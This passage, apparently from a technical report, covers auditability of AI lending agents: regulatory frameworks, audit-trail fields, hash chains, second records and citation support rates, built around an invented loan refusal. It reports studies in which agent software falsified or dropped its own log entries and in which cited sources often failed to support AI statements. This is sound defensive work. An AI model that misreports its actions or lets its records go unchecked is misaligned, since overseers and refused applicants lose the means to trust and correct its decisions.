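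The guideline lets the required level of explainability vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, and reviewers confirm that outputs are "appropriately explainable". This is milder than the requirement described in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026), which says banks and insurers must prove how their AI makes decisions by the deadline. On dependability, the guideline calls for "reliable outcomes" and performance thresholds, which the institution sets itself. It also calls for repeatable practices in developing models, but a repeatable development process can still produce an agent that answers differently from one run to the next.

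### Draft EU rules for medicines make repeatability a condition of use

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine makers follow to keep their products safe and consistent. In July 2025, European regulators opened a consultation on a proposed annex on AI. *Annex 22*, as published by PIC/S, an international body of medicine inspectorates, applies to critical uses, which have a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they "provide identical outputs" when given identical inputs). Under the draft, models that might give different outputs for identical inputs "should not be used" for critical tasks, including generative AI and large language models. When these are used for non-critical tasks, a qualified person must remain responsible for checking that their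 outputs are suitable.

The loan agent would fail this condition because its search queries vary from run to run. Scilife, a software vendor, explains the draft using the example of a system that grades tablets from photographs. That system could pass, but two photographs of the same tablet are never quite identical, so determinism alone would not guarantee that the tablet gets the same grade twice. The draft separately requires the maker to describe the common and rare variations in the input, test the model on data that represents them, and watch for inputs that drift outside the tested range.

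The draft also does not treat a repeatable answer as a correct one. An expert in the process must set performance measures and acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. People who had access to the test data should not train the same model. During testing, the system records which input features contributed to a decision, and someone reviews whether they were relevant. After deployment, the maker must document any change to the model, the system or the surrounding process and decide whether it requires a new test. This duty would fit the loan case well, since replacing version 6 of a policy with version 7 changes the process.

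The ban on language models may be dropped. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), and the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that respondents favoured enabling generative AI and that EMA was reassessing the ban, with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice. According to Scilife, the workshop did not amend the draft. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the July 2025 text as a consultation draft. Until a final version takes effect, manufacturers work under the general annex on computerised systems, which regulators last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

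The draft can fairly be criticized for banning a class of technology when the concern is whether a system returns identical outputs under a fixed configuration. It would exclude even a language model system that did so. The caution has some basis, since Yorke found that answers changed even at temperature zero, but a rule requiring makers to demonstrate this property would be easier to defend than one based on the assumption that their systems lack it.

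### What the two main voluntary frameworks add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and three of them overlap with the requirements discussed here.

"Valid and reliable" is the basis for the rest. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. As in fault-tolerant computing, an agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not reliable.

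"Accountable and transparent" covers whether people can get information about a system and its outputs, and who is responsible for the results. NIST treats it as a condition that applies to all the other characteristics. NIST does not list traceability as a separate characteristic, but it recommends recording where training data came from to support transparency.

NIST then divides "explainable and interpretable" into two ideas that many writers merge. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what an output means in the context of the system's purpose. Roughly, transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how, and interpretability covers why. In the loan example, the agent retrieved a policy and refused the loan. It did so by comparing 1.18 with 1.25, and the refusal means that the bank considers the margin between cash flow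 and debt service too thin. A clear statement of that meaning could therefore satisfy a contract that demands "interpretable" outputs in NIST's sense, even without an account of how the system reached its decision.

The framework directs organisations to demonstrate validity and reliability, document limits and examine risks to transparency. It does not set metrics, pass marks or an acceptable level of risk.

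ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation controls its AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Annex A contains 38 controls, and the organisation decides which apply and must justify those it leaves out.

Several controls produce records that would help with the loan. One requires the organisation to document the data resources a system uses, and another requires a process for recording where that data came from. A control on testing requires documented measures and criteria. The control on event logs lets the organisation choose at which stages to keep them, but requires them at least while the system is in use. Another control divides responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers, which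 would naturally include whether the bank or the provider holds the record of the agent's steps.

None of these controls specifies which fields a log must contain or how many times a test must be run. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for managing AI, so a bank could hold a valid certificate on the day its agent applied the superseded policy.

### The case for principles and the case for fixed tests

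Supervisors who prefer principles argue mainly that generative AI and agents are progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, as Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. SR 26-2 adds that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A uniform test can also waste effort. Regulatory Council observes that forcing a drafting assistant through a validation process designed for quantitative models "produces paperwork, not assurance". Annex 22 supports the argument about speed, since regulators were reconsidering its main exclusion within a year of proposing it.

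Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that although the federal guidance stopped short of rules, examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

Critics reply that principles leave the hard questions to the firms they are supposed to constrain. An American Banker article criticises SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. Stanley accepts that detailed guidance may be impractical but says banks must still deal with the risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks.

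The argument from speed is convincing for numerical thresholds, which can become outdated quickly and should differ between a drafting assistant and a lending agent. It is much less convincing for records, which a bank can keep even if it changes models. An auditor who has only the word "appropriate" to work with will also struggle to fail anyone. Draft Annex 22 offers a workable compromise in its rule on acceptance criteria. It sets no numbers but makes an expert in the process responsible for defining them, and it calls for documentation and approval before testing starts. A bank can adopt that rule for its own agent without waiting for a supervisor to require it.

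### The frameworks compared

In the table, "named" means that a framework mentions a property but gives no test for it. Regulation B has the clearest test for a single explanation, and only draft Annex 22 makes identical outputs a condition of use.

| Framework | Auditability | Interpretability | Traceability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and agents | Independent experts challenge the model, not single outputs | Named | Inventory of models, not of outputs | Outputs compared with real outcomes, against the bank's own thresholds |
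| OCC examiner framework | Named, with no enforceable standard | Named, as a factor in rating risk | Named, as an optional inventory entry | Named, with optional monitoring |
| Regulation B | Records of the application and the reasons for refusal | Reasons must be specific and reflect the actual basis | Information used in the evaluation must be kept | Absent |
| OSFI E-23 | Independent review of the model | Named, at a level that varies with use | Data lineage and model version, not the version of each source | Named, with thresholds set by the institution |
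| Draft Annex 22 | Test plan, criteria, data and results must be kept | Review of the features behind decisions during testing | Control of changes to model, system and process | Identical inputs must give identical outputs, with no set number of runs |
| NIST framework | Named, under "accountable and transparent" | Named, separately from explainability | Named, for training data | Named, under "valid and reliable" |
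| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audits of the management system, not of outputs | Named, as a possible objective | Event logs and data provenance, with contents left open | Tests against the organisation's own criteria |

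## Record which versions and steps produced the output

Laws and frameworks mostly let whoever keeps a log decide what goes in it, so the bank has to decide what to record about its lending agent. It needs an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of what the system did and who approved what, protected against undetected change. Some entries describe a single output, such as the loan refusal, and others describe a change to the system, such as a new version of the lending policy.

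The bank has to choose which fields to log before the agent runs, because data that wasn't recorded usually can't be recovered later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if checking a rule requires a field that no relevant log entry contains, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. If the log omits policy versions, an auditor therefore cannot determine from it whether the agent applied the policy in force.

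### What to record for each output

For every output, the bank should record:

- the input, as the agent received it, with the time and the case number
- the model identifier the bank requested and the one the provider returned
- the version of the prompt, meaning the standing instructions to the model
- the settings the software actually sent
- every document the agent retrieved, with its version
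- every tool call, with its arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool) and its results
- errors, retries and any default the software substituted
- the final output
- any human action, with the person's name and what exactly that person approved or changed

The settings in a log have to come from the request itself. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a set of experiments on financial agents, reports that older logs of two Claude models gave the temperature as zero although the requests had never included a temperature. In the same older data, the software sometimes replaced an answer it could not read with a default decision and did not log the substitution. If a bank's default were "refuse", a formatting error could lead to someone being refused a loan, and the log would show the refusal as the model's decision.

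Recording tool names is not enough either. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent called the same four tools in the same order in three runs. In one run it searched with a different term and found no history, while in the other two it found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. The three runs would have looked identical in a log of tool names. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that the minimum fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient of an email.

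The log should also separate what the model proposed from what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype with separate fields for the proposed action, the rules the software checked, the human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields identify the retrieved sources, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task. The prototype leaves out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers and their contracts may prohibit logging it. The bank should still keep the explanation it gives the applicant, marked as the agent's account.

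Approvals need particular care because a logged click shows only that someone using the account pressed a button. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email with an attachment, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of permission for that recipient and file. An underwriter's approval is better evidence if it names the application and the decision, and if a system other than the agent records it.

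### What to record for each change

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* groups changes by stage of a model's life cycle. A company that trains its own model starts by recording its training runs and the sources of its training data. A bank that uses a hosted model starts when it selects the model, and records the version, the restrictions on its use, the intended purpose and the person responsible. While adapting the model, the bank versions its prompts, document libraries and tool definitions, and keeps the test results on which it based its approval. At deployment, it records which configuration went live, when and for which users. After that, it adds monitoring results, incidents and repairs.

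Human decisions get their own entries. An approval authorises a step. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within stated limits of time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the bank's licence covers this use. Each entry records who made the decision, the reasons, the evidence, and the systems and conditions it applies to. Banks often keep this information in emails and tickets, where it is hard to match with the technical history.

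The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools log each relevant event, and staff enter approvals through a form or a command. The storage layer adds entries and never overwrites them. The use layer lets a reviewer check the trail, filter it by model or deployment, and export part of it. All entries share a few fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so that a reviewer can join entries from different tools. A provider that will not share its raw logs can still give the bank a signed reference to an entry and a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version.

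An industry can add its own rules to this scheme, such as requiring approval before any deployment. The bank could require that no new policy version take effect until an entry shows that someone has removed the old one from the agent's search library. This rule would have caught the mistake with version 6 before it affected any applicant.

### The record of the loan refusal

The table shows what a full record of the invented refusal might contain. A gateway is software that all of the agent's traffic with other systems must pass through.

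| Field | Entry | System that should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 4127, 10 January, 10:02 | Application system |
| Input | Request to assess application 4127 | Application system |
| Model | Dated version requested, same version returned | Gateway |
| Prompt | Lending instructions, version 14 | Gateway |
| Settings sent | Temperature 0.2, at most 800 tokens | Gateway |
| Tool call 1 | Fetch figures for 4127; result: cash flow 118,000, debt service 100,000 | Accounts system |
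| Tool call 2 | Search for "minimum cover ratio"; no reply within 5 seconds | Gateway |
| Retry | Same search; result: lending policy, version 6, section 3 | Policy library |
| Output | Refuse, because cover is 1.18 and the policy requires refusal below 1.25 | Gateway |
| Human action | None before the bank sent the refusal | Application system |

The record of changes would show that the head of credit risk approved version 7, effective 1 January, and cited the analysis behind the new thresholds. It would contain no entry for the withdrawal of version 6. With both records, a reviewer can find the cause of the wrong refusal in minutes and search for every other application that retrieved version 6 after 1 January.

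Records this complete are rare, at least in research. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* looked for five elements in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. The most complete study recorded three.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Somebody with access to the log could change "version 6" to "version 7" after a complaint. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes this as

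*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ its fingerprint, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

A toy rule shows how the chain works. Suppose three entries contain the numbers 12, 35 and 8, and the starting value is 0. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 3, add the content and keep the last two digits. The first fingerprint is 12. The second is 3 × 12 + 35 = 71. The third is 3 × 71 + 8 = 221, which leaves 21.

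If someone changes the second entry from 35 to 36, a reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 72 where the log has 71, and 24 where it has 21. If someone removes the second entry, the recalculated third fingerprint is 3 × 12 + 8 = 44 instead of 21. Swapping two entries would also cause a mismatch.

### What a hash chain misses

If someone deletes the third entry, the remaining fingerprints, 12 and 71, are still correct, and the chain is just shorter. Recalculating the chain therefore can't reveal that the newest entries are missing unless the reviewer has something to compare the end of the chain with. To allow this comparison, *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI-assisted work in genetics, lets the reviewer keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere else. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* is wrong on this point when it states that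 recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail.

Keeping the fingerprints elsewhere also helps against a forger who controls the whole log. Such a forger can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the new chain will pass the check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that readers still have to trust the operator of any log that stays under that operator's control. If the bank sends the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every hour, it can no longer secretly rewrite anything older than an hour.

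Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They conclude that this is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. A bank that already has an auditor or uses a timestamping service probably doesn't need the blockchain.

Entries can also disappear without anyone tampering with the log. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision in a hash chain before answering. Over 70 runs, 65 of them with faults such as database crashes and full disks, clients sent 155,946 requests, and every decision they received was in the chain. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries before writing them safely to disk. In five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but all five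 chains still passed the check.

The bank should therefore store the record of a refusal safely before it sends the refusal, and hold the decision if the log is unavailable. For a low-risk task, the agent could continue and mark the gap. Storing the record first can leave log entries for decisions that never reached the client, as happened 287 times in Shaw's fault tests. Because an entry for a decision does not prove that anyone acted on it, the log needs a separate entry for the action.

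The hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent falsify its own record as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28.

### Compare the log with a second record

A missing entry is hard to notice even when someone repeats the run and compares the records. In a test on 6 September 2026, Khatchadourian ran two small models three times each on eight invented bookkeeping cases, for 48 runs. Four cases required the agent to look up three values with tools. The other four supplied the values in the prompt, so tool calls were optional.

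All three runs of each case gave the same decision and followed the same path. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every record, and in another version deleted all the tool calls. The agreement scores stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from every repeat. In each version, a check for required tools flagged 24 of the 48 damaged records but missed the other 24, where the deleted calls had been optional. The software that runs the tool calls had kept its own list of completed calls. Comparing the records with this list identified all 48 damaged records in each version and raised no false alarms on the intact ones.

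The test shows that agreement between runs is not evidence of a complete log. It does not show how often real logs lose calls, because Khatchadourian deleted the calls deliberately. Both records also came from the same running program, so one fault could have removed a call from both.

Dai and colleagues provide evidence on both points. They used a separate process to keep a second record of all traffic between the agent's software and the model, and of the programs the agent started. In one set of 28 runs of an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, 19 of the agent's own records lacked tool calls the model had made. When the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor its rejection. Among all 365 unaltered records from five agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

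Mechanical comparison with the second record detected alterations far better than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals, while one model flagged 49% and 5%. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the mechanical comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It can miss a change to a run's last tool result, because the software never sends that result back to the model. It also depends on the operator leaving the second record alone, although a copy held by the model's provider can serve as a check.

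None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, so the bank has to arrange a second record itself. It could compare the agent's log with the policy library's own list of searches and with the letters the bank sent. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing in both directions, as financial auditors do. A log entry with no matching search or letter may be invented, and a letter with no log entry suggests that a decision went unrecorded. The comparison would miss anything absent from both records, which could include a search that bypassed the library's normal interface.

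### Storage and speed

Storage is cheap enough that it rarely justifies a thin log. Suppose that the bank's AI systems produce 50,000 outputs a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes (kB):

50,000 × 20 kB = 1,000,000 kB = 1 gigabyte (GB) a day

Six months, or 183 days, come to about 183 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Dai and colleagues' second record took 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, mainly because it included repeated copies of files that two of the agents rewrote at every step. At that ratio, the bank would need about 690 GB for both records.

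Copying whole documents into every record makes a log large. If each record contains a full copy of a 200 kB lending policy, the daily total rises from 1 GB to 11 GB, or about 2,000 GB over six months. The bank can instead store each policy version once and put only its version number and fingerprint in each record.

How long logging takes depends on how safely the system stores each entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 0.048 milliseconds per event, while Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds to run a check before each action and keep a protected record. Shaw's system waits until each entry is safely on disk, which took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second on a laptop, but 19.4 in the worst of five repetitions.

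If the bank's 50,000 outputs arrive over eight hours and each needs ten entries, the average is about 17 entries per second. That is only slightly below the rate in Shaw's worst repetition, so a busy hour could cause delays. Splitting the log into several chains would help, because four chains together handled about three times as many decisions as one.

### Full content, fingerprints and the duty to delete

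A fingerprint lets a reviewer confirm that a document is the one the agent retrieved, but nobody can recover the document from it. If the bank keeps only the fingerprint of version 6 and then overwrites the file, the reviewer can no longer read the rule the agent applied. Khatchadourian adds that the fingerprint of a tool's result doesn't show where the result came from or whether it was correct. For consequential decisions, the bank needs to keep the content too, to judge the output and rerun the case later.

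The content includes personal data, which the GDPR forbids the bank to keep for longer than it needs. People can also often have their data erased, though not where the law requires the bank to keep it. But if the bank deletes an entry from the middle of a hash chain, the chain fails the check just as it would after tampering.

The usual solution is to store the content outside the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only fingerprints and basic facts, such as the time and the tool's name, in the chained entries, and keep the encrypted content elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the encrypted content when its retention period ends and logs the erasure as a new entry. The chain still passes the check, and a reviewer can still see what the decision was.

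The fingerprints that remain can still reveal personal data. If an entry contains the fingerprint of a yearly cash flow that is a whole number below 10 million, a computer can calculate every possible fingerprint within seconds and find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before calculating the fingerprint, and erasing that value together with the content.

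Encryption also limits what an investigator sees. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every event has its own key, so the bank can open the record of one refusal without opening anyone else's. Each batch of events also has a master key that lets whoever holds it read the whole batch, so the protection depends on the bank handing over only the keys to the relevant events.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* goes further and recommends logging basic facts in preference to raw text, and recording who looks at the log. It also warns against using logs to watch employees, which matters here because the trail names underwriters and the decisions they overrode. Preferring basic facts is reasonable for an assistant that drafts internal emails, but for the lending agent it would remove the figures and search results that exposed the wrong refusal. The bank should therefore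 keep the full content in encrypted form for as long as financial services law requires, and longer if a complaint is still open. The lending policies contain no personal data, so the bank can keep every version indefinitely.

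## Trace each statement in the output to its source

The log of the loan refusal lists the documents the agent retrieved, but not which document bears out which statement in the output. A citation, the reference a system attaches to a statement, is supposed to supply that link. It can leave five questions open:

- Does the source exist?
- Does the source support the statement, meaning that it bears the statement out?
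- Was it the version in force on the relevant date?
- Is the statement right?
- Did the model in fact use the source?

Software can look up whether a source exists, yet AI systems still cite sources that don't. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that five graders put 350 queries about orthopaedic recommendations to the model and received 2,736 references. The model had invented 7.13% of them, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail.

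A real source on the right topic may still not support the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz would also check whether the source was current on the date of the analysis and whether it has the legal status the system gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, is not binding law.

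A statement can be false even when its source supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a source may be outdated, and that a statement with a poor citation may still be correct.

The hardest question to answer from outside the model is whether it used the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether the model cites a passage is separate from whether the statement came from it. Even a well-formed citation therefore does not prove that the model used the source. Conversely, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found statements in chatbot answers that matched search results the answers never cited. The bank's log proves that the agent had version 6 of the policy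 available, but 1.25 is a round figure that the model could also have learned in training. To find out whether the agent used the policy, the bank would have to run an experiment, such as changing the figure in the document and rerunning the agent.

### How to calculate a support rate

The reviewer first splits the output into checkable statements, leaving out greetings and headings. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep any statement whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does. The reviewer then attaches the evidence retained from that run to each statement, preferably down to the page or data field. Next, the reviewer applies a written rule for what counts as support, and finally counts:

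support rate = supported statements / checkable statements

*Replayable Financial Agents* expresses the same quantity as

*F* = (1 / |*C*|) Σ 1{*g*(*c*, *E*) = supported}

where *C* is the set of checkable statements, *c* is one of them, *E* is the retained evidence and *g* is the support rule. The term in braces counts as 1 if the rule returns "supported" and 0 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on how finely the reviewer splits the text into statements. In one answer that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quoted guideline passage contained the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. The sentence fails if the reviewer counts it as one statement, but scores 1 out of 2 if the reviewer counts the starting week separately.

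Unresolved statements can change the rate even more. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. The study's checking model could score 12,175 statements against a cited page and judged 5,735 of them (47.1%) supported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and counting them as unsupported lowers the rate to 33.4%. For a further 2,618 statements, the readable pages offered no support and at least one cited page was unavailable. Counting these as unsupported too lowers the rate to 29.0%. All three figures describe the same answers, so a report should give the number of unresolved and uncited statements next to the rate.

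Numbers need their own rules. A checker that only looks for matching figures would accept a statement that swaps cash flow of 118,000 with debt service of 100,000, because both numbers appear in the evidence. Units and periods also matter, since debt service of 100,000 a month would be a very different case. Rounding is harmless in most statements but not near a threshold. A cover ratio of 1.246 is below a minimum of 1.25 but would appear to meet it if rounded to two decimal places.

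Some statements also need several pieces of evidence. In the loan case, no document contains the ratio 1.18; it has to be calculated from the cash flow and the debt service. A rule that requires a single passage to support each statement would reject the ratio.

An output may contain no reasons to check, such as the single word "refused". The formula then divides zero by zero, and software that substitutes 100% would give this uninformative output a perfect score. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting that there was nothing to check.

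### Four supported statements and an outdated policy

Written out in full, the agent's reasons for refusing the loan contain four statements.

| Statement | Evidence | Supported? | Source current on 10 January? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash flow is 118,000 | Accounts record for application 4127 | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly debt service would be 100,000 | Accounts record for application 4127 | Yes | Yes |
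| The cover ratio is 1.18 | The two figures above, divided | Yes | Yes |
| The policy requires refusal below 1.25 | Lending policy, version 6, section 3 | Yes | No, version 7 had replaced it on 1 January |

The support rate is 4 out of 4. A more careful reading of the evidence would not change it, because version 6 does contain the rule. Nothing the agent retrieved shows that version 7 exists, so a checker with only the retrieved documents cannot find the fault. The checker also needs the bank's register of policy versions, with the dates each took effect and expired.

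The bank could build the date into its support rule. One of the labels Taranukhin and Shwartz propose is "out of scope", for a source that does not apply because of its date, jurisdiction or status. With that label, the rate drops to 3 out of 4. It seems better to report the two counts separately, since a 75% rate alone would not show whether the agent had invented a rule or quoted an expired one. A statement can also be correct when its source has expired, as this one would have been if version 7 had kept the 1.25 threshold. Whoever judges the decision then has to determine whether the refusal followed the policy in force.

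### How often citations support the statements in AI answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported.

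Agnoli and colleagues collected AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Their checking model was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements it could score. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

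The study also graded the answers against criteria written by physicians and found essentially no correlation between support and accuracy, so a reader could not have used the support rate to pick out the medically sound answers. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation is that the model writes an answer from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that fit, but the study could not test this.

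Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, asked 222 synthetic questions and told the models to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Most models attached a genuine quotation to over 90% of their claims. But genuine quotations supported every point of the claim only 34% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 had genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims and full support for 37.1%. When another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Opus had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the missing evidence was therefore in those sections, but Opus hadn't quoted it. Explicitly asking for quotations that cover every point helped most models, but some genuine quotations still didn't support the whole claim.

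For law, the best available figures count bad answers rather than unsupported statements. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they retrieved legal documents first and vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The hallucinations counted include answers that attribute a claim to a real source that doesn't support it. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. These counts show that the problem is growing in court, but they don't give an error rate without the number of filings that used AI.

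AI research assistants search the web and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on research queries and used another model to compare each statement with the page it cited. Among the proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. Allowing more searching, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, reduced GPT-5.4's share of supported statements from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

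Those figures may be somewhat harsh, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The tasks, models and rules all differ, so the gap between the two sets of results is not evidence of progress or decline. If a vendor gives a single percentage, the buyer should ask for the rule used to decide whether a source supports a statement.

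In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where errors begin in three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it, most of them faulty or missing citations rather than invented content. Telling that agent to avoid uncited information and giving it original passages instead of other agents' notes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

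### A finance system built around source chains

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a system that builds the source links before the model writes anything. The system starts from an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. It stores financial evidence in a graph in which every item belongs to a page, every page to a filing and every filing to a company.

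The system identifies the company, financial concept and period mentioned in the question. It follows links from these, drops weak paths, and excludes any evidence that belongs to another company. It then ranks the remaining evidence and passes the highest-ranked items to the model. For each item, it records the path, the scores and the full chain back to the company.

Lunyakin tested the system on 145 questions about company reports and compared it with ordinary keyword search. All 426 items the system selected had a complete source chain. None came from the wrong company, while 16.8% of the items from keyword search did. For example, keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report first for a question about Amazon's net income.

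The gains in the answers themselves were much smaller. Lunyakin scored citations with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of cited records that are right) and recall *R* (the share of right records that the answer cites):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An answer that cites the one right record and one wrong record has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The graph system had an average F1 of 0.515, and keyword search had 0.463. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 11.0% and 11.7%, under a strict automatic scorer that gave no credit for paraphrases. The test was fairly easy for retrieval because all systems searched the same pool of only 189 prepared records.

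The chains cover the evidence the model received but not the statements it wrote, although the aim was to make every claim traceable. Lunyakin leaves it to future work to measure what share of the statements the evidence supports. The system is also less strict about dates than about companies. A matching period improves an item's score, but the system doesn't exclude items from other periods, and 20.5% of the evidence for questions that named a fiscal year came from the wrong one. The bank's agent could fail in the same way if its search only preferred current policies. Lunyakin plans to make the period a hard limit, and the bank should do the same with effective dates.

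### Tracing an output to training data

If no retrieved document contains a statement, the model may have learned it in training. OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for possible origins by finding stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by their similarity to the whole answer. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds because the institute has indexed the data in advance.

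A match shows that the model's training data contained the wording. It does not show that the matched document influenced the output, meaning that the output would have been different or less likely without it. The phrase "cover ratio below 1.25" may occur in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing. Conversely, the model could have learned the same rule from a document that worded it differently, which would produce no match. The tool's creators warn users not to treat matched documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Testing influence directly would require retraining the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for individual outputs.

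Text matching still helps to spot copied passages or find a likely origin of an odd claim, but it requires access to the training data. The institute publishes this data for its OLMo models, but most providers of hosted models do not, so the bank probably could not trace a threshold that its agent had learned in training. The bank can instead require every threshold in an output to match a retrieved policy, and send the case to an underwriter if any does not.

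### How far to trust automatic checkers

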